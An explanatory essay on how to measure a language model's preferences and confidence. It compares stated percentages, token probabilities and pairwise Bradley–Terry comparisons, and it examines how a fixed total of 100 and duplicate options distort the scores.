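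A gap between percentages and choices also doesn't show which is wrong. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* describes a pilot with 300 airports in which the model's single choices were also far more concentrated than its written distribution, but it draws nearly the opposite conclusion. It interprets the single choice as the model's best guess and the written distribution as its beliefs about all the destinations. Real travellers don't all fly to Chicago, so the written distribution is clearly more plausible for simulating air travel.

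*BehaviorBench* (2026) compared both methods with data on human behaviour. Researchers either asked a model for individual responses many times and collected the results, or had it write out the distribution for the whole population at once. For most general-purpose models, the written distributions were closer to the human ones. The pattern reversed for models built specifically to imitate human behaviour. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when asked for individual responses and last when asked to write out the distribution. These results support written percentages as estimates of how many people would pick each option. This is compatible with Sun and Zhang's finding that written percentages fail as forecasts of the model's own choices.

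Part of the mismatch may arise because models are bad at choosing in proportion to a probability, even when they know what it is. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) gave models exact probabilities for choosing between two actions. When the probabilities were unequal, Google's Gemma 4 chose the more likely action in all 23,040 of its immediate answers. Raising the temperature made the choices of another model, Qwen3.8, less extreme, but it did not bring any of the models with downloadable weights to the required frequencies. Three frontier models given a randomising tool used it in all 1,080 of their decisions, so the difficulty is probably in producing random choices rather than in following the instruction. A model that wrote 70% for Pampers might therefore choose Pampers every time, even if 70% accurately reflected how strongly the considerations favoured it.

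For the treasurer, the mismatch matters most if the model's choices are a better guide than its percentages. The percentages could contain useful information about the projects and still predict those choices poorly. The gains that Wang and colleagues found with written distributions were in correctness, not in predicting choices. But if the percentages also don't change when a project becomes much more expensive, as in the diaper study, they are hard to defend either as information about the projects or as predictions of the model's choices.

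### Confidence that follows commitment

A second line of evidence comes from Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, which tested whether the confidence a model states in a single answer reflects the chance that the answer is right or the model's readiness to stand by it. The experiment adapted a method from animal research, in which a rat makes a choice and then decides whether to wait for a possible reward or give up and start again.

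A model first answered a question. In a second, separate request, it saw the question and its answer and rated how likely the answer was to be correct, either by picking one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or by writing a number from 0 to 100. Neither request mentioned the step that followed. In a third request, the model saw the question and its answer again and decided whether to show the answer to a user or abstain. Four models that answered without reasoning at length went through this procedure on two sets of multiple-choice questions, for eight combinations of model and question set.

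Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well each confidence score separated right answers from wrong ones, and again to measure how well it separated the answers the model kept from those it withheld. The *decision–truth gap* is the second AUROC minus the first. A positive gap means the score predicts the model's decision better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Kumaran also computed the gap for the token probability of the chosen option, after adjusting those probabilities using a separate set of questions.

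| Score | AUROC for correctness | Range of the gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, ten labels | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

The median for the 0-to-100 scale excludes one combination, in which Gemma 4 wrote 100 for more than 98% of its answers. The gaps persisted when Kumaran removed a warning to be careful from the third request. They also appeared in four reasoning models, which rated their confidence with the ten labels. For these models, the gap was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16.

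A positive gap alone doesn't prove that the number measures something other than correctness. Suppose a model keeps every answer it rates 70 or more and abstains on the rest. The rating then predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, no matter how poorly it separates right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ten-label confidence that token probability could explain. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model would abstain (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Kumaran concludes that part of stated confidence is tied to commitment and independent of the truth.

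The remainder could also come from a shared error. A model might overestimate its chance of being right, perhaps because a question resembles familiar ones, and then make the same mistake when it decides whether to show the answer. That error would predict the decision but not whether the answer is right, even though the model was estimating correctness both times. Under either explanation, part of what makes the reported confidence high or low is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

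Kumaran also examined the activity inside Gemma 4 just after it answered and before it received the third request. A simple classifier trained on this activity predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Kumaran then shifted the activity along a direction associated with stated confidence, after removing the part of that direction shared with token probability. Shifting it towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, so the state behind the stated confidence seems to influence the later decision, not just correlate with it.

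These findings support only part of the critics' case. They weaken the idea that a stated percentage is the probability of being right, but they also show that written confidence can be closely connected to what a model does next, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the number is just text that fits the request. However, Kumaran's models rated one answer they had already given, and that rating didn't have to add up to a fixed total with ratings of the alternatives. In the diaper study, GPT-4o had to divide 100 points among brands before choosing any of them. The treasurer's request is more like the diaper study in this respect.

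### Token probabilities are no gold standard

Both studies treat token probabilities as the better measure, one of choice and the other of correctness. Supporters of stated percentages reply that token probabilities also have serious faults. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) tested them with sentences whose correct probabilities follow from numbers in the text. In one example, someone blindly draws a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones. Red should have a probability of just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. A rule that always assigns 70% to the more numerous colour came closer to the correct probabilities than any of the 12 models tested.

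Irrelevant details in the prompt also affected the answers. The smaller GPT-4o-mini tended to pick the more numerous colour when the prompt mentioned white first, but whichever colour came first when it mentioned white second. Lovering and colleagues found that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant made the probabilities much more concentrated in several models, including GPT-4o, which was used in the diaper study. Its near-unanimous choice of Pampers below 30 cents may therefore exaggerate a modest advantage, much as its 99.7% for red exaggerated a lead of one marble.

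All of those models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones have similar problems. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Gemma 4 made 23,040 identical decisions, a far more extreme pattern than the probabilities in the prompt. Reasoning also pushes token probabilities towards 1, as Michael and colleagues warned. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in three small Qwen3 models, which reasoned through multiple-choice common-sense questions 64 times each. In at least 97% of these runs, the token for the final answer had a probability above 0.99, yet the models answered only 67% to 81% of the test questions correctly.

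Yaldiz and colleagues suspected that the final token merely copies the conclusion of the reasoning. They tested this by replacing a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. On the common-sense questions, the model switched to that answer in 92% to 99% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The token probability thus measured how clearly the preceding text indicated an answer.

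Sun and Zhang's proof still holds for such models, but model belief loses its advantage. If the deciding token has a probability near 1 in every run, model belief is close to 1 for the chosen option and close to 0 for the rest, which is no more informative than the choice itself. The uncertainty is now in which line of reasoning the model writes, so many runs are again needed to find out how often it would pick the van. Sun and Zhang acknowledge that reasoning models are harder to measure, partly because companies may not reveal the full reasoning and partly because a model may weigh several options before settling on one.

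Researchers can recover some of the lost information from the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, including those in the reasoning. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) tested this on mathematical questions, and using the full response gave a lower calibration error than using only the final answer's tokens for every combination of model and dataset. An unlikely step in the middle of a solution can reveal a mistake that isn't apparent from the final token's probability. But the resulting number rates only one worked solution, so it doesn't show how 100 points should be divided among three projects.

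Many users can't obtain token probabilities. Two of the four reasoning models in Kumaran's study did not provide them for the answer options. For the other two, Kumaran usually had to cut off the reasoning after 95% of its length and ask for an immediate answer, because the probabilities after the full reasoning were too close to 1 to be useful. On the questions where both measures were available, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did in four of seven combinations. The interface that Sun and Zhang used for GPT-4o returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, which is enough for two diaper brands or three charity projects but not for 300 airports.

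## The case for relying on comparisons instead of stated numbers

Users who can't see a model's token probabilities can still ask it which of two options is better. Advocates of pairwise comparison recommend ranking options from many such answers, so that the model never has to write a percentage. Software calculates a score for each option from the model's choices and converts the scores into percentages only if someone needs them.

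Much of the argument comes from work on model judges, which are language models that evaluate texts such as other models' answers. Sood argues that a small gap between two stated scores, such as 0.81 and 0.86, is often hard to interpret because a judge's scale can compress near the top, drift over time or shift with the length of the answer. Choosing the better of two answers may be much easier for the same judge. In *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, Cattelan (2012) similarly argues that people find it easier to compare two things than to rank a list, and that a comparison can separate things they would otherwise put in the same category of "like" or "dislike".

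### From choices to percentages

The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a number, its *utility*, and assumes that the chance of choosing option i over option j depends only on the difference between their utilities:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

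Here $\theta_i$ is the utility of option i. If two options have equal utilities, each has a one-half chance of being chosen over the other. If one option's utility is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%. Software searches for the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. Only differences between utilities affect these probabilities, so analysts can place zero anywhere, for example at one option's utility.

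Suppose the treasurer's comparisons yield utilities of 1 for the van, 0.5 for the website and 0 for the bookkeeper. The model should then choose the van over the website 62% of the time, the website over the bookkeeper 62% of the time and the van over the bookkeeper 73% of the time. To get percentages for all three projects, the treasurer raises e to the power of each utility and normalises the results. The van's share is

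$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + e^{0.5} + e^{0}} = \frac{2.718}{2.718 + 1.649 + 1} \approx 0.51$$

The website gets 31% and the bookkeeper 19% (the total is 101 because of rounding). These figures are close to the 50, 30 and 20 that the model originally wrote, but they have a definite meaning. Each estimates how often the model would pick that project if it had to choose one of the three. The estimates are extrapolations, because the model only chose between two projects at a time. The calculation assumes that the odds of the van against the website, about 5 to 3, stay the same when the bookkeeper joins the list.

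The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927. In Thurstone's version, an option's utility varies from one judgment to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and whichever option has the higher value at that moment wins. The chance of choosing i over j is

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Cattelan applies the model to 303 students in Vienna who chose between six European universities, two at a time, for a semester abroad. With Stockholm set at 0 and the square root fixed at 1, London's utility was 0.98 and Paris's was 0.56, so the model predicts that a student will prefer London to Paris with a probability of Φ(0.42), or 66%. In the survey, 186 students preferred London, 91 preferred Paris and 26 had no preference,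 which also gives London 66% if the undecided students count half for each city.

The percentages depend partly on which formula the analyst chooses. According to *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026), random noise from the Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided curve, leads to the formula behind 51, 31 and 19, while noise from a bell curve leads to Thurstone's. The difference is small here. If the van beats the bookkeeper 73% of the time in both models and the website's utility is halfway between theirs, Thurstone's formula with equal variances gives about 52, 31 and 17.

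The model's decisiveness has a larger effect. For one-word answers without reasoning, halving the temperature doubles every difference in utility, which changes scores of 51%, 31% and 19% to 67%, 24% and 9%. Unless the analyst applies a correction, an option that wins every comparison gets an infinite utility and therefore 100%, however small its real advantage.

The results are therefore choice probabilities, not shares of value. Adding 10 to all three utilities would leave every percentage the same, so the bookkeeper's utility of 0 doesn't mean that a bookkeeper is worthless. Cattelan points out that two people can make identical choices when one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all. The treasurer can't tell from the comparisons whether any project is worth the money, though adding "keep the money" as a fourth option would help.

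### The number of questions

Comparing options in pairs takes more requests than asking for percentages, which a model can write for a whole list in one reply. A list of n options contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the treasurer's three projects form three pairs, but ten options form 45. Asking about each of those 45 pairs in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the option listed first, takes 90 questions. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, compared 144 scenarios, which form 10,296 pairs, and asked about each pair ten times, for a total of 102,960 requests.

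Researchers can ask fewer questions by skipping some pairs. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used software that repeatedly picks the pairs likely to be most informative, and this gave more accurate results than the same number of questions about random pairs. Researchers can also add an option later without starting again, but they have to compare it with at least one of the old options, because otherwise its utility can't be related to theirs.

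### How well utilities predict choices

Mazeika and colleagues used comparisons to study what models value. They asked 23 models which of two possible events they preferred, drawing the pairs from 500 descriptions such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked about each pair in both orders, combined the answers and fitted Thurstone's model to them. Larger models gave more coherent answers. In the largest ones, the chance of a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as the models get larger.

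Zhou and Ackerman repeated the method in June 2026 with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2 (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*). The options came from four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and political policies. For each model in each domain, they fitted utilities to thousands of choices, then used those utilities to predict the model's choices in held-out pairs. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% of the time in each of the 28 combinations of model and domain.

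Some of these predictions were easy. In three domains, the options included how many people or animals would survive, and the models almost always preferred saving more of the same group. But accuracy was 92.1% for policies, which have no such number. This accuracy shows that the utilities put options in roughly the right order. It is little evidence that the distances between the utilities are right, because a prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's choice, whether the predicted chance of that choice was 55% or 95%.

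### A ranking that does not motivate

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether these utilities work as incentives. They told a model it was entering a writing competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its text won. One version of the prompt named an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and another named one from the bottom third. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. A panel of three other models compared the texts without knowing what was at stake.

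Texts written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. More than half of the 8,400 pairs were tied, and wider gaps in utility did not produce more wins. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

The models could write better or worse texts when the prompt gave them another reason to. Texts written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time against texts written without one. Telling the model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2%. When winning would fund something harmful, the texts won 40.5% of the time against texts written with no outcome at stake. This suggests that the models did not ignore the sentence about the sponsor.

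Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of preferences that guide behaviour elsewhere. They did not test the most advanced models, and a promise of funding in a prompt is only one kind of incentive. Still, the result weakens the claim that comparisons reveal a model's preferences while stated percentages do not. This matters less to the treasurer, because a model can give good advice about the van without having a preference about whether the charity buys it.

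### One ranking or several

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all the choices come from a single ranking plus some noise. In September 2026, Chawla, Thompson and Young tested this assumption in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven models with downloadable weights every pair within each of four 50-item lists and asked which joke was funnier, which city had more people, which isotope had the longer half-life, or which of two people a runaway car should hit. They asked each question in four wordings and presented each pair in both orders.

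Suppose each option has one utility and the same kind of noise affects them all. If the van beats the website 70% of the time and the website beats the bookkeeper 60% of the time, the van must beat the bookkeeper at least 70% of the time. The models' choices broke this rule more than random variation could explain, even when Chawla and colleagues analysed each combination of wording and order separately. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

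Chawla and colleagues propose that a model behaves as if it draws on several rankings, each coherent. Suppose a model uses three rankings equally often: van, website, bookkeeper; website, bookkeeper, van; and bookkeeper, van, website. Two times out of three, it would choose the van over the website, the website over the bookkeeper, and the bookkeeper over the van. A single Bradley–Terry fit would give all three projects 33% and hide this cycle.

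Their model describes this with the formula

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1 - \alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

In this formula, the language model uses ranking k with probability $\pi_k$ for each comparison. It then picks at random with probability $\alpha_k$, and otherwise follows Bradley–Terry with that ranking's utilities. With up to five rankings, the formula predicted choices in unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking did in most cases. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

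A model's several rankings may reflect confusion rather than several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, since only one order of the cities can be right. On the moral dilemmas, the same model's choices were spread over almost five rankings, while Gemma 4 31B's followed only one.

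These results do not rule out every statistical model with one utility scale. The rule about choice rates holds when the noise is the same for all options, but the version of Thurstone's model that Mazeika and colleagues used gives each option its own variance. If a language model judges one option less consistently than the others, its choices could break the rule even if it has only one ranking. Chawla and colleagues compared their predictions only with forms of Bradley–Terry, and they acknowledge that noise shared between options could also look like several rankings.

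*Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026) found less structure of either kind. Five models, including GPT-5.2, chose which of two violations of moral principles, such as fairness and loyalty, was worse. Each model compared all 21 pairs of seven principles at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. The researchers read these choices from the probabilities of the first token. In 36 sets, one ranking agreed with the more likely choice in every pair, but in only 8 of those did the model give the higher-ranked option a probability of at least 0.9 every time. Only 13 of the 60 sets were compatible with a mixture of rankings.

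If a model's choices come from a mixture of rankings, how often it chooses one option over another in some pairs limits how often it can do so in others. If the van is above the website in 90% of the rankings that the model uses and the website is above the bookkeeper in 90%, both must be true in at least 80%, so the model should choose the van over the bookkeeper at least 80% of the time. A model that does so only 70% of the time still has a clear favourite in each pair, but no mixture of rankings can produce all three rates. The two studies can both be right, because several rankings may predict choices better than one without reproducing them exactly. The studies also tested different models, and those in the November test answered without reasoning.

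Reversing the order of the options had a larger effect. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level, it changed the ranking of the principles or the places where the choices failed to form one. At one severity level, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and second from last in the other. Yet averaging each model's choices across all 12 sets gave a neat ranking for four of the five models, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this average ranking did not match any of the 12 sets.

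Averaging over both orders is the usual way to cancel out a preference for the first option, but it can create a ranking that the model follows in neither order. Part of the mismatch may have a better explanation, since the average also combined severe and mild violations, which could reasonably call for different rankings. The treasurer can avoid that problem by keeping the question the same and comparing the results from the two orders before combining them.

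### When the lower-scored answer wins

The choice between scores and comparisons matters because the two can conflict. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often they do. Model judges scored answers one at a time from 1 to 5, with no fixed total, and also compared them in pairs. In the simplest conflict, an answer that scored 3 beat one that scored 4 in a direct comparison. The paper also counted a conflict when two answers had the same score but one won, or when their scores differed but the comparison was a tie. The rates below are therefore upper limits on how often a lower-scored answer won.

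| Judge | Scores conflict with comparisons | After the remedy | Contradictions in groups of five answers | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.65% | 29.15% | 54.69% | 17.76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73% | 23.75% | 37.03% | 8.46% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32% | 14.89% | 15.22% | 4.40% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 22.60% | 24.33% | 6.01% |

The remedy for scores uses the judge's token probabilities. If a judge gives "3" a probability of 0.62 and "4" 0.38, it will usually write 3, but the probability-weighted average is 3.38, which keeps information that a whole number loses. The full method also asks for scores on a 100-point scale before converting them back. Conflicts fell for all four judges, but 15% to 29% of the pairs still conflicted.

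The last two columns of the table concern contradictions among the comparisons. Most involved ties, with the judge rating A equal to B and B equal to C but preferring A to C. The standard method counts a pair as a tie whenever the judge changes its answer after the options swap places. Wang, Song and colleagues instead added up the judge's probabilities from both orders and took the most likely result. This greatly reduced the contradictions, but accuracy improved much less. GPT-4o's agreement with the reference answers rose from 78.7% to 81.5% of pairs, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 80.4% to 81.6%. Much of the gain in consistency may simply come from having fewer ties.

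Some of those contradictions are also harmless. A judge that can't detect small differences may reasonably find A equal to B and B equal to C, but still notice the larger difference between A and C. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, use this to defend comparisons against the charge of inconsistency. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-probabilities of the two results of a comparison differ by exactly the gap between the options' utilities. Reversing a choice between two nearly equal options therefore has little effect on the fit, while reversing a choice between options that are far apart is strong evidence of an error.

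Brocai and Becker tested this with six small models that compared school texts and student essays for which human ratings existed. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B kept its choice in only 22% of pairs when the two texts were swapped. Its final ranking still had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, about the same as the 0.69 of GPT-5.4-nano, which kept its choice in 78% of pairs. Across all models and both collections, consistency on the most distant pairs correlated strongly with the accuracy of the ranking (0.90), but consistency on the closest pairs correlated only weakly (0.25).

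Consistency can still help decide which judges to trust. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, extended Bradley–Terry to estimate the reliability of several model judges from their comparisons alone. Their method ranked texts better than simple averaging did, and the judges it rated reliable tended to produce fewer cycles.

The defence of inconsistent comparisons works best for long lists. Errors on close pairs average out only if each option is in many comparisons, and each of the treasurer's projects is in only two. If the van and the website are close, a single unstable comparison could decide which one the charity funds. That would matter little if the two projects really are almost equally good, but a near-tie may also mean that the model can't distinguish a good project from a bad one.

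## What a fixed total of 100 does to the scores

Percentages that must add up to 100 can't show whether any of the treasurer's projects is worth the money, and neither can pairwise comparisons. Suppose the model first rates the van 90 out of 100, the website 80 and the bookkeeper 70, with no fixed total. Normalisation divides each rating by their sum, 240, so the van gets 37.5%, the website 33.3% and the bookkeeper 29.2%. If all three projects were hopeless and the model rated them 9, 8 and 7, they would get the same percentages. The treasurer would see the van win narrowly in both cases and couldn't tell from the percentages that in the second case the charity should keep its money.

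Dividing each rating by the total preserves the ratios between ratings but not the gaps. Ratings of 30, 20 and 10 become 50%, 33.3% and 16.7%, while ratings of 90, 80 and 70, which have the same gaps, become 37.5%, 33.3% and 29.2%. Shares of value therefore need a scale with a natural zero.

Percentages from different lists also don't show which project has the higher rating. A project rated 60 gets 50% next to two projects rated 30, while a project rated 90 gets only 33% next to two others rated 90. If the treasurer compared this year's percentages with next year's, the weaker project would look stronger. Longer lists lower the scores too, because the average share is 33% with three options and 10% with ten.

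As with comparisons, adding "keep the money" to the list restores some information about how good the projects are overall. If the model rates that option 20, the good projects get 34.6%, 30.8% and 26.9%, and keeping the money gets 7.7%. The hopeless projects get 20.5%, 18.2% and 15.9%, and keeping the money gets the highest score, 45.5%.

If each percentage is the probability that a project is the best one, the total has to be 100, because exactly one project can be the best (ignoring ties). The fixed total is a problem when the treasurer wants to know how good the projects are, since several can be good at once.

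### Scores that move against each other

With a fixed total, one project can gain points only if another loses them. Suppose the model rates the van 50, the website 30 and the bookkeeper 20, and the treasurer then tells it that a dealer has cut the van's price. The van's rating rises to 80 and the other two stay the same. After normalisation, the van has 61.5%, the website 23.1% and the bookkeeper 15.4%. The website has lost almost seven points, although the treasurer learned nothing new about it. The ratio of the website's score to the bookkeeper's is still 1.5, so ratios are a safer guide than single scores to what has changed.

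The size of this effect follows from the fact that a constant has no variance. Take k options whose scores $p_i$ all vary equally from one reply to the next, with variance σ² and the same correlation ρ between every pair. Then

$$0 = \mathrm{Var}\Bigl(\sum_i p_i\Bigr) = k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

If the scores must sum to 100 and all vary in the same way, the correlation between any two is −1 for two options, −0.5 for three and about −0.11 for ten. With three options, a reply that gives the van 6 points more than usual will give each of the other two 3 points less on average. Someone who collected a thousand replies and found a correlation of −0.5 between the van and the website might conclude that the model treats them as rivals, but the fixed total alone produces that figure.

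### One option under two names

Suppose the treasurer drops the bookkeeper, and the model gives the website 40 and the van 60. The treasurer then finds two nearly identical vans and lists them as separate options. If the vans split the 60 points evenly, each gets 30. The website, still at 40, now ranks first, although neither project has changed.

The model could instead keep the ratios as they were, with each van scoring one and a half times as much as the website. Scaling 40, 60 and 60 to sum to 100 gives the website 25% and each van 37.5%. The website's score has then fallen from 40% to 25%, and the total for buying a van has risen from 60% to 75%.

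Which answer is right depends on what the percentages mean. If they are probabilities of being the best project, the second dealer doesn't make a van more likely to be the right purchase, so the two vans should share 60. The treasurer's mistake would then be to rank the three lines separately instead of adding the vans together first. If the percentages are shares of value, each van is as good as the original one, so 25/37.5/37.5 is correct. If the prompt doesn't define the percentages, the model may use either meaning.

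If the ratios stay fixed, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on the list. Economists call this *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. The Bradley–Terry calculation relied on it to extend choices between pairs to all three projects. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the classic objection in 1960, and *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) retells it. A music lover chooses between a recording of Debussy's quartet and a recording of a Beethoven work, and picks the Debussy three times out of five. A second recording of the same Beethoven work then joins the list. With fixed ratios of 3 : 2 : 2, the Debussy's chance falls to 3/7, so the listener now usually picks a Beethoven recording. It is more believable that the listener would still pick the Debussy three times out of five and divide the other choices between the two Beethoven recordings.

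*RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives a starker example, in which people name their favourite pet. Suppose half choose "dog" and half choose "cat". If the ratio between those two shares must stay fixed, adding "feline" to the list gives each word a third, so the share for "dog" falls even though "feline" is only a synonym for "cat".

### What people do with a fixed number of points

Market researchers have long used *constant-sum* measurement, in which people divide a fixed number of points between products. *Intensity Measures of Consumer Preference*, published by John Hauser and Steven Shugan in 1980, sets out the theory for such data, including the conditions that must hold for the points to measure how strongly someone prefers one product. In 2000, Paul Bottomley, John Doyle and Rodney Green compared point allocation with direct rating, in which people score each attribute of a product without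 a fixed total. When people repeated the task, direct rating gave more reliable weights than point allocation. A plausible reason is that allocation makes people do arithmetic while they judge.

People's answers also depend on how finely a list divides the possibilities. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory, from 1994, starts from the same formula as normalisation. A description of an event has a certain amount of support, and its judged probability is its support divided by the total:

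$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

However, support depends on how an option is described, and a detailed description usually gets more than a general one. "Heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" brings more to mind than "a natural cause", although they cover the same deaths. According to *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), Tversky and Koehler's explanation was that unpacking an event draws attention to its components. In the treasurer's case, a van with a support of 60 might become two vans with 45 each. The website would then score 30.8% and each van 34.6%. These scores fall between the results of sharing the points and keeping the ratios.

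Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described a simpler bias in 2005. They found that people who assign probabilities to a list of possibilities lean towards an equal share for each, so their answers change when the same possibilities are divided differently. For example, suppose a person gives 40% weight to equal shares and 60% weight to their real opinion, which is 40 for the website and 60 for the van. They will answer 44 for the website and 56 for the van. If the van is listed twice, the equal share drops from 50 to 33.3, and the answers become 37.3 for the website and 31.3 for each van entry. The van's total rises by almost seven points, but the website now ranks first.

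### Duplicates and irrelevant options in a decision model

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested these effects on Jev, a decision model, rather than on a chat model that writes out percentages. Jev scored possible labels for customer requests and news stories, such as the customer's purpose. For each text, they first offered Jev the right label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third option and measured how the odds between the first two changed. They focused on texts for which both labels had received at least 5%.

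One of the added options was a paraphrase of the wrong label. The table compares Jev's average answer with the two simple rules.

| | Right label | Wrong label | Paraphrase of wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paraphrase | 65.6% | 34.4% | – |
| Prediction if ratios stay fixed | 48.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Prediction if the two wordings share equally | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Jev's answer | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

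When a paraphrase of a label was added, nearly all of the points Jev gave it came from the original label, as in Debreu's example, but the paraphrase got only about a third of the pair's combined share. If these averages held for the treasurer's 40 and 60, the website would get about 39, the first van 40 and the second van 21, so the first van would barely stay ahead of the website. On the banking requests, adding a paraphrase changed Jev's top choice in about 15% of cases, compared with 5% to 6% for other added options and 1% when Rajput and colleagues repeated the question unchanged.

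A label from an unrelated subject took at most 0.1% of the probability, but it typically changed the odds between the other two options by a factor of about 1.2, beyond the variation between identical requests. Normalisation can't cause this, because dividing every score by the same total doesn't change the odds. Jev's score for each option apparently depends on the whole list. The effect grew with the length of the list, and with 255 options, most of them off-topic, the odds typically changed by a factor of nearly 2.8. According to the researchers, a shift of that size could move a probability of 0.70 to as low as 0.46 or as high as 0.86.

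Two smaller models behaved differently. Kev-4B scores each option independently and then normalises, so adding an option hardly changed the odds between the existing ones, but adding a paraphrase of the wrong label greatly reduced the right label's probability. Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an ordinary language model, had the whole list in its prompt. Rajput and colleagues read its token probabilities for the option names, and adding one option typically changed the odds by a factor of two to three.

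The treasurer could avoid the problem by asking about each project separately. When Jev was asked a yes/no question about each option, its scores barely depended on the list. But picking the option with the highest "yes" score gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than asking one question about all the options together. With 128 options, the separate questions gave the right answer 69% of the time, compared with 85% for the joint question. Including all the options in one question helps Jev choose, but it also makes the scores hard to carry over to another list.

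### When separate answers add up to more than 100

If a model scores each option in a separate conversation, nothing forces the scores to sum to 100, so their total can show whether they behave like probabilities. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, ran an early version of this test with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models. They asked in separate requests for the probabilities of events such as rain and cold on a random day in England, and of their combinations. The probability of rain plus the probability of cold without rain should equal the probability of rain or cold. The models' answers broke such rules in much the same way as people's do, though the larger models broke them less.

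Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation in which a judgment mixes evidence with a prior assumption that any event is about as likely as not. If the underlying probability is θ, the evidence amounts to N imagined cases and the prior has strength β, the average answer is

$$\frac{N\theta + \beta}{N + 2\beta}$$

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1, so each estimate is four-fifths of the event's real probability plus 10 percentage points. The answers for k options, exactly one of which is right, add up to (N + kβ)/(N + 2β), which here is 1 for two options, 1.1 for three and 1.8 for ten. The total is correct for two options because the errors cancel, which fits the finding, also discussed in *Surprisingly Rational*, that people's estimates for an event and its opposite tend to add up correctly.

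Some models' totals are too high for this explanation, because a pull towards one-half can't bring the total for ten answers above 5, however weak the evidence. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) reports a total of 9.56, or 956%. GPT-4.1 was asked how many years a certain Mufti of Tunisia held office. It answered two, when the correct answer was three, and then stated its confidence in that answer and in nine alternatives, each in a separate request. It gave 100% to eight of the ten answers and 80% to the other two.

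Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute confidence totals above 1 to *suggestibility*, meaning that a model that knows little about a question becomes more confident in a claim because the claim is in the prompt. They tested this with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions, with ten candidate answers for each. They asked the model whether each answer was correct and took the token probability of "Yes" as its confidence. The ten confidences often added up to more than 1, even for questions the model had answered correctly, and the total tended to be higher for those it had got wrong.

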